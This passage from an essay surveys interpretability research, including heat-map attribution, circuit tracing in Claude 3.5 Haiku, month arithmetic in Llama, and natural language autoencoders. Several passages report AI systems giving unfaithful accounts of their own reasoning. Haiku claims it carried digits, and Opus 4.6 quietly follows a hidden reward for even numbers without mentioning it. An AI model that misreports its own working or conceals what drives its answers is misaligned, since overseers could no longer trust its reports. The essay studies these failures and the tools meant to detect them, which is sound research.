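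A model with one input shows why. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.1 at the baseline, a normal temperature of 37°C, and 0.4 for a patient at 41°C. Temperature must get a score of 0.3 because it is the only input. It gets that score both in a network where the risk climbs steadily up to 41°C, so that cooling the patient slightly would lower the prediction, and in one where the risk peaks at 40°C and then declines, so that cooling her slightly would raise it.

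The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't imply that SHAP is always wrong. It gives the right answer for a purely additive model like the bank's rule. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found these methods unreliable in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant inputs changed. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they swapped the markers.

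### Where the methods stand in 2026

Attribution methods are still widely used, and researchers now test them more carefully, with mostly discouraging recent results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys the methods and the tests of their faithfulness, and offers a checklist for reporting them.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, re-examined one of the field's best-known successes, a heat map that seemed to show a network recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a watermark; in the second, half of each did; and in the third, none did. The watermark was a useful clue only in the first condition, and those networks did use it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.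 But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark strongly in all three groups of networks. Whether a picture had a watermark explained at least 45 per cent of the variation in the methods' scores, while whether the watermark was a useful clue in training explained at most 3 per cent.

The maps may have been right in one respect. The networks that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when one appeared, so it probably did affect their outputs. But an engineer would be using the maps to find out whether a network had learned a shortcut, and the maps could not show that.

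In hospitals, heat maps are supposed to help doctors notice when a network is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this on more than 300,000 decisions by each of two networks. They had trained the networks on NIH X-rays and also tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. About half or more of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest, assuming that a map pointing elsewhere would be a warning sign.

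On new NIH images, the concentration of one network's Grad-CAM maps distinguished correct flags from false alarms no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.484. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the cut-off, had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the heat-map measure to a detector based on confidence never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the detector for one network worse. LIME and SHAP did little better than Grad-CAM, which had passed the 2018 randomisation test. The measure is crude, since a map can fall on the chest and still highlight the wrong part of it. But the maps also located findings less accurately than radiologists, who marked the right spot for 89 per cent of findings in the Stanford images. The better network's maps peaked there for only 58 per cent.

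Researchers have also tried attribution on features inside a network, where they can check the scores by altering the features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features with the effect of altering each one. Features with larger scores tended to have larger effects, with a correlation of a little under 0.3. The scores did not reliably predict whether the effect would be positive or negative.

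### Whether to insist on interpretable models

Because of problems like these, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article, whose title begins "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models", that nobody should use a neural network for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model would do as well. She reasoned that a separate explanation can't match the network in every case, because then it would be equivalent to the network and people could use it instead. The explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong, and its users won't know when. She also complained that heat maps show where a network found evidence but not how it used that evidence. In one of her examples, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "husky" looks much the same as the map of evidence for "flute".

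Her argument remains influential. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the French journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who restates it and suggests that the law could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

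The reasoning about explanations, however, applies only to an explanation meant to reproduce everything the network does. An explanation with a smaller aim, like the clerk's note about the applicant's debt payments, can be completely right. Rudin's practical point still holds, because a doctor who reads a curve can discover a problem she would not have thought to test for.

The proposal also depends on whether interpretable models are as accurate. For tables of named inputs, the pneumonia results support Rudin, and she gives a similar example from criminal justice, where a few rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial program. For images, there is less evidence, and it is newer. Lobet and Chiaromonte report that their redesigned networks, which add up scores for parts of a picture, lost no accuracy, and that the scores picked out the relevant shapes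 at least as well as Grad-CAM did. Much of this testing used artificial pictures of simple shapes, which are far easier than X-rays. Anyone can see how the scores add up to the output, but a neural network still computes the scores, so the design would not help a doctor find out why one patch of lung scored highly.

The philosopher Alex London thinks that medicine should not insist on explanations. In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how diseases work have often supported treatments that later turned out to be useless or harmful. He thinks a treatment is justified by careful evidence that it works, and that a model should have to meet the same standard. If regulators demanded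 interpretability even when that made models less accurate, patients could be harmed.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it sets a higher standard for models than it may seem to. Researchers use trials to establish that lithium works, giving it to some patients and not to others. The pneumonia networks had only predicted what happened to patients whom doctors were treating in the usual way. A trial that used their predictions to send people home might have exposed the asthma problem, but some patients could have died. The project had planned a clinical trial, and its researchers rejected the neural networks partly to avoid that risk. Drug trials carry risks too, but laboratory and animal studies catch many of the dangers first, and reading a model can catch some of its dangers before a trial.

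The X-ray cases fit London's view better. Zech and colleagues discovered the drop in accuracy by testing their network at a third site, without needing to understand how the network worked. Yet testing at other hospitals doesn't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then be accurate at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

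DeGrave and colleagues defend attribution on more modest grounds, as a way to find faults before a model reaches patients. A heat map used this way only has to suggest something to test, as it did with the side markers, and doesn't have to be a faithful explanation. Janizek told the Allen School that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only when one looks at many. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a technique that sorts large numbers of heat maps into groups, so an engineer can see whether a network handles some images oddly. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network to redraw healthy X-rays as COVID-19 cases, a form of counterfactual explanation, and it often altered the markers too.

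This is a reasonable use if somebody does the follow-up experiment. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that many of the leads will be false, because the methods tend to highlight whatever is conspicuous. Heat maps may also miss shortcuts that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can pick up a patient's sex, age or race from medical images and use it to predict disease. If that information is spread thinly over the whole picture, as the clues to the hospital were, a map of important regions will not show what the network is using.

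She could look for it in the activations instead. Researchers have only begun to do this for medical images. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches a chest X-ray network for the components that respond to written annotations. It reports finding no earlier study that had identified such a mechanism in a medical network of that type.

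## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Researchers have gone further in tracing the activations of language models than those of X-ray networks. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following a single output back through the features that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company was selling at the time. One of its simplest cases is the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku gets right without writing out any working.

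### Two paths to 95

People who learned addition at school usually start from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Haiku's features work in parallel instead. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". On another, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The two results together activate a feature for 95. (There is also a path of middling precision, which makes the estimate of size a little better.)

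A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the sum. Suppose the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the sum must be 95, which is 3 away, and not 85, which is 7 away. The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the estimate is already based on both numbers in full.

The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature switches on when its total input passes a threshold, and each of the two numbers adds its own amount to that total. If the first number, a, adds u(a) and the second, b, adds v(b), then

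[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If a feature detected "the sum is 5" in one step, both brackets on the left would have to be above the threshold, since 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. But then at least one bracket on the right would also be above it, so the feature would switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 too. The model therefore has to recognise narrower combinations first and then combine the results.

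To test this account, the researchers altered features inside Haiku and ran the sum again. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit, and the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. That match may be partly luck, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when 6 + 6 would have suggested 92. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

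Texts that don't look like sums give better evidence for the label "6 and 9". The feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes is due to end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the model predicted 1998. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" would have failed this kind of test.

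### The explanation that Haiku gave

The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When the researchers traced how it produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The model did deal with the 6 and the 9 separately, as it said, but nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying a 1, or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

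Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters to produce correct answers. Neither process requires the explanation to match the method. Nisbett and Wilson suspected something similar of the shoppers who chose stockings. By their standard, Haiku's explanation is not evidence of introspection, because anyone who had been to school could have guessed it.

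One could object that "How did you get that?" can be a request to show that an answer is right, and that Haiku was answering that request. Wittgenstein compared giving a reason to showing the working of a sum. On this reading the reply is fine, because anyone who follows its steps will get 95. People do this too. A mother who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may tell her son that 7 × 7 is 49 and that another 7 makes 56. It would be odd to accuse her of confabulating, since she told him what he needed to know.

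A cautious defender of Haiku might concede that the comparison with the mother is limited, because she can also say, if he insists, that she simply remembered it.

Haiku's reply, by contrast, lists its steps in the past tense, as things that had happened. If the model was only showing that the answer was right, asking it more plainly which internal steps led to 95 should get a different reply, such as that it doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues report a single exchange with an ambiguous question, so we can't tell from it whether Haiku was describing how it got the answer or only showing that the answer was right.

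Either way, a user who wants to know what happened inside the model gets a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The same paper traces examples of written reasoning that did not match the computation behind the answer. With a sum this does little harm, because the user can check the answer. If a bank's language model explained its decision about an applicant with "because of her debts", she could not check the decision in the same way.

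### A readable substitute for the model

The features in these cases do not come from Haiku directly. A language model of this kind has layers of units called neurons, which process the information at each token, and attention layers, which move information from one token to another. A single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to do the neurons' work with parts that are easier to read. These parts are the features. Each one reads the model's activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. Training reduces the total of two quantities:

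loss = (squared difference from the neurons' output) + λ × (penalty for active features)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the substitute easier to read but a less accurate copy of the model. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at any token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

The substitute does not match the original model closely when it runs on its own. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the largest substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add a correction for what the features fail to reproduce and use the attention patterns from the original model's run. These changes force the output to match the original's exactly.

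From the corrected substitute they calculate an attribution graph, a diagram of which features drive which. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) × g(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and g(s → t) is how strongly s is connected to t on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature is 0.5 (invented figures), it contributes 2 to "Texas". Adding up all the arrows that arrive at a feature gives its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential features. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

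The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change the activations in Haiku that correspond to a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could have produced this same output either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by memorising the ending from similar sentences in training.

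The graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "say Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The other skips Texas. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model stopped naming capitals.

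They then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" ones, the output became "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on the shortcut, this swap would not have changed the output.

The method has also worked on a medical question. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and raised liver enzymes, and asked Haiku which other symptom a doctor should check for. Haiku suggested disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the question didn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku's unwritten diagnosis changed, and it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which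 would point to a gallbladder problem.

### The interchange test

The theory of causal abstraction generalizes the Dallas swap into a test of whether a simple causal model, A, describes what a network, N, does. For the Dallas sentence, A first finds the state that contains the city, then finds the capital of that state. The variable V is the state, and L is the place in the network that supposedly holds it.

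Take an original prompt o (Dallas) and a second prompt c (Oakland). The network passes the test for this pair if

N with L set to its value on c, run on o = A with V set to its value on c, run on o

On the right, setting the state to California gives Sacramento. On the left, a researcher copies the activations at L from the Oakland run into the Dallas run and reads the output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two sides agree. If they agree for every pair and every variable in A, then A is a causal abstraction of the network on those prompts. Lindsey and colleagues' swap was looser, because they raised and lowered feature activations rather than copying exact values.

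The hard part is finding L, since a variable may be spread over many activations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, let a computer search for it. If h(o) and h(c) are the lists of activations at one layer on the two prompts, the new list is

h = h(o) + R(Rᵀh(c) − Rᵀh(o))

R picks out a few directions in the space of possible activations. The formula replaces the part of h(o) along those directions with the matching part of h(c) and leaves the rest unchanged. The search adjusts R to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. A search with enough freedom could make almost any theory look right, so it matters that the researchers allowed only a handful of directions (at most eight for months) and checked the result on separate prompts.

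### Month arithmetic in Llama

Feucht and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, used this test on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" One swap took the month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If the theory is right, the output should be December, two months after October. Just before the neurons of layer 18, swaps of the month or of the number of months succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after them, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work almost every time. The model therefore seems to combine the month and the number of months in those neurons.

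To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Earlier work had found that its activations for the months form a circle, but the model does not go round this circle to find the answer. The researchers showed this by copying results from one kind of question into another. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made it output 14 or, oddly, 114. These reverse swaps succeeded in over 60 per cent of cases and never made the model output a month.

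The mechanism also explains some of Llama's mistakes, such as its wrong answer to "twenty months after October". In 63 per cent of swaps from questions that the model had answered incorrectly, the copied activations still produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases the addition had worked, and the error came in converting the sum into a month, here 30 into June. An engineer can use this to identify which step to repair, which she could not do from the wrong answer alone.

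Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents a number by its remainders after division by several other numbers, and adds the remainders for each divisor separately.

| Number | Remainder after dividing by 2 | By 5 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These three remainders determine only the last digit. Remainders for larger divisors give the other digits less precisely, an arrangement rather like Haiku's. In Llama, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, do this work for sums involving months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain sums. But when Feucht and colleagues set the remainders directly to change an answer, they had to multiply the signal by ten. As with the strong current in the monkeys' brains, an intervention that large may not show how the system normally works. Goodfire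 also calls its account incomplete.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition and Dallas examples are among the successes, and even in those the graph captures only a small part of what the model did. In a medical example about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The features for a heart attack or similar condition were active, but the graph linked his symptoms to them only weakly.

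Some of the gaps come from the method. The corrections contain information that nobody can interpret. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. The interventions also hold some activations fixed, which guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most trust in changes to the final output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

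The substitute can also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. Since a feature can contribute to every later layer, a chain of several steps can turn into a set of one-step shortcuts with the same result, and the penalty on active features encourages this. This happened in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The objection doesn't apply to the two-step route through Texas, because the swap changed Haiku itself, but it might apply to a graph that nobody has tested in this way.

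Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried the method on GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number larger than 11. Earlier researchers, using a different method, had found neurons that favoured years later than the starting year, whatever that was. Circuit tracing gave a different description. The substitute's features were readable, but some of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. One would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790.

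A feature can also track something closely while having little effect on the model's output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name, but removing fifteen at once still left 98 per cent of answers correct. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to have less effect on the output. Similarly, activity in the brain area LIP closely followed a monkey's choice, but silencing the area changed little.

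### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Much of this trouble comes from using a substitute, which researchers adopted because they thought neurons were unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire's Cammarata argued that this was a mistake. The best-known supposedly unreadable neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects the pointed, V-shaped outline they share. He also finds that neurons in language models come to detect additional, related patterns during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

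Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures measure different things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate for GPT-2 XL of about 70 per cent, from a random sample of 500 neurons. Much of this large increase must come from better tools and a different standard, since the neurons are the same.

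Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a version of Llama that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two otherwise unrelated subjects. In this work, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

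Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well a written description of a neuron captures what the neuron does. In a fairly easy test, another model used only the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder one, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons mix meanings.

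If neurons are this readable, researchers can do without the substitute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a computation can be described with about as few neurons as learned features, and they trace computations through the neurons directly. Researchers who do this don't have to worry that a substitute works differently from the model, but they still have to find out how the neurons combine.

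Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that the new results change the general picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that nobody can guarantee a complete account, because a neuron with a harmless function may do something else in combination with others. Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor supports this worry, since knowing exactly what each transistor did didn't by itself explain how the chip ran Donkey Kong.

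Another complaint is more practical. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that by 2025 different teams had drawn different maps of features for the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When researchers used such maps for tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better. This is a fair criticism of the maps as tools, but it is a weaker objection to the results on Dallas and the month questions, where the evidence is a predicted change in the output rather than a label.

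### Concepts without a name

The researchers could describe what they found in all these cases because people already had words for Texas and for numbers that end in 5. A network might also use a pattern that matches no human concept, and even methods that translate activations into sentences would still have to describe that pattern in words.

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they searched its activations for directions that separated the line of play it preferred from a weaker alternative. They discarded directions that human games could account for equally well, and those they could not teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions.

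They then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players first solved a set of positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally attempted new positions. All four did better at the end. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of a network's concepts from examples, without anyone defining them.

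By Ylikoski's measure, a grandmaster who can now predict AlphaZero's move in a new position understands something about the program, even if she can't say what she has learned. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, so the study can't show that people could learn the rest. If the bank's network refused the applicant because of a pattern that is similarly hard to describe, a loan officer might learn to recognise it after seeing enough files but still be unable to explain the refusal in the letter to the applicant.

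## Translating a model's internal state into sentences

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message written entirely in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when researchers changed the vodka to champagne, which suggests that the mention of vodka was not the cause.

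*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new tool that turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. For this message, the descriptions suggested another cause. They referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. The descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

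This made the researchers suspect the training data. If somebody had translated foreign messages into English but left the replies in the original language, a model trained on these pairs would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples of this kind. The full causal explanation has four steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

| Link | Evidence |
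|---|---|
| The training data paired translated messages with untranslated replies. | Researchers found such examples in the data. |
| These examples taught the model to look for a user's native language. | The explanation fits, but the paper reports no retraining without the examples. |
| The model represented this user as a Russian speaker. | The descriptions suggest it, and the champagne test shows that the reply did not depend on the vodka. |
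| That representation led to the Russian reply. | It came before the reply, but the paper reports no experiment that removed it. |

Only the first link has a direct check independent of the tool. Still, the faulty data is good evidence that the tool detected something real, because the researchers guessed at an unusual mistake before they found it.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

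An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more restricted form. In a natural language autoencoder, that form is a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the tool to the public as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text.

It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, a list of thousands of numbers from a single layer at a single token, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original list of numbers. If h is the activation and r is the rebuilt version, training reduces

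loss = average of |h − r|²

where |h − r|² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to a good reconstruction.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, m:

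fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − r|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the average activation is (0.4, 0.2), guessing that average would give an error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, so the fraction for this activation is 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

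The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, or its ordinary meaning to have anything to do with the activation, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by another Claude model, which read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

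These measures seem to have worked. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Private codes are still possible, though. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes, where he knew the correct description of every activation. In all five standard runs, the two models developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on.

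The starting summaries also affect what the tool writes later. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which autoencoders with different starting summaries rebuilt activations about equally well, but their descriptions were not equally believable. Readable English therefore comes mostly from how training begins, and a good reconstruction does not show that the description is true.

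### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Better evidence comes from changing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave them a direction, d, in which to push the model's own activation at the line break:

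new activation = h + s × |h| × d/|d|

Here |h| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists, and s sets the strength of the push. When s was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

This intervention shows that the activation at the line break can affect the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can turn an edited sentence into a useful change. But pushing an activation towards "mouse" might make the model more likely to write that word whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme, but the replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research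 had located the planning. The tool may have been applied to a layer in Opus that matters less for the rhyme.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of its internal state and pushed its activation in the corresponding direction. It gave odd numbers much more often, and pushing the activation in a random direction had less effect. The edit contained no number for the model to copy, so this is stronger evidence than the first experiment that the descriptions had captured something about the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version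 of the model.

### Invented details

The description of the rabbit activation also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The verbaliser confabulates, like people who explain choices they never made. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its claims against the model's input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once.

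The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which individual claims were true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, although training might be expected to remove claims that contribute less.

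Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that as the reconstructions improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects. In descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, 76 to 93 per cent of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

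The unsupported claims, which make up at least three-quarters of each description, may still be useful, because a claim about what the model is about to write can be correct without any support in the text so far. Lek and colleagues also gave the descriptions to another language model and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. It was right at least 96 per cent of the time. The invented surname "Ellzell" is wrong but resembles "Grizzell", which suggests how both results can hold.

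Some of the invented details may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. It is a full language model, so it can turn a hint of Korean history into a likely king or chronicle. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier tools of this type and found that, on some tasks, the verbaliser could have got everything in its descriptions from the original text.

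Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made checkable claims substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Another model judged the claims by checking them against the text. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to prove false. The reward also cannot directly correct claims about the model's reasoning, because the text does not show whether they are true.

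### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is faithful. In their example, a description claims that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate a state, and that the state represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation it has to rebuild. If so, someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction noticeably worse.

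An identifying description picks out an internal state, while a characterising description says what that state does. In the Dallas example from the previous section, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first suggests how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only "Texas" from each description would score them equally.

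One objection is that editing "rabbit" to "mouse" did change the poem. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they say that the edited word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the poem then showed what that activation did. They argue that the evidence about its role came from the intervention, and that a false description leading to the same activation would have had an equally high reconstruction score. They seem right about what the score measures. Their argument shows that researchers need some other reason to believe characterising claims, not that such claims are usually false.

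In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a related weakness on an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. He took descriptions from 40 conversations and had another model write alternatives that changed one, two or four claims but kept nearly all the wording. One alternative only changed "trademark" to "copyright". He then ran each version through the reconstructor and checked which produced an activation closer to the real one.

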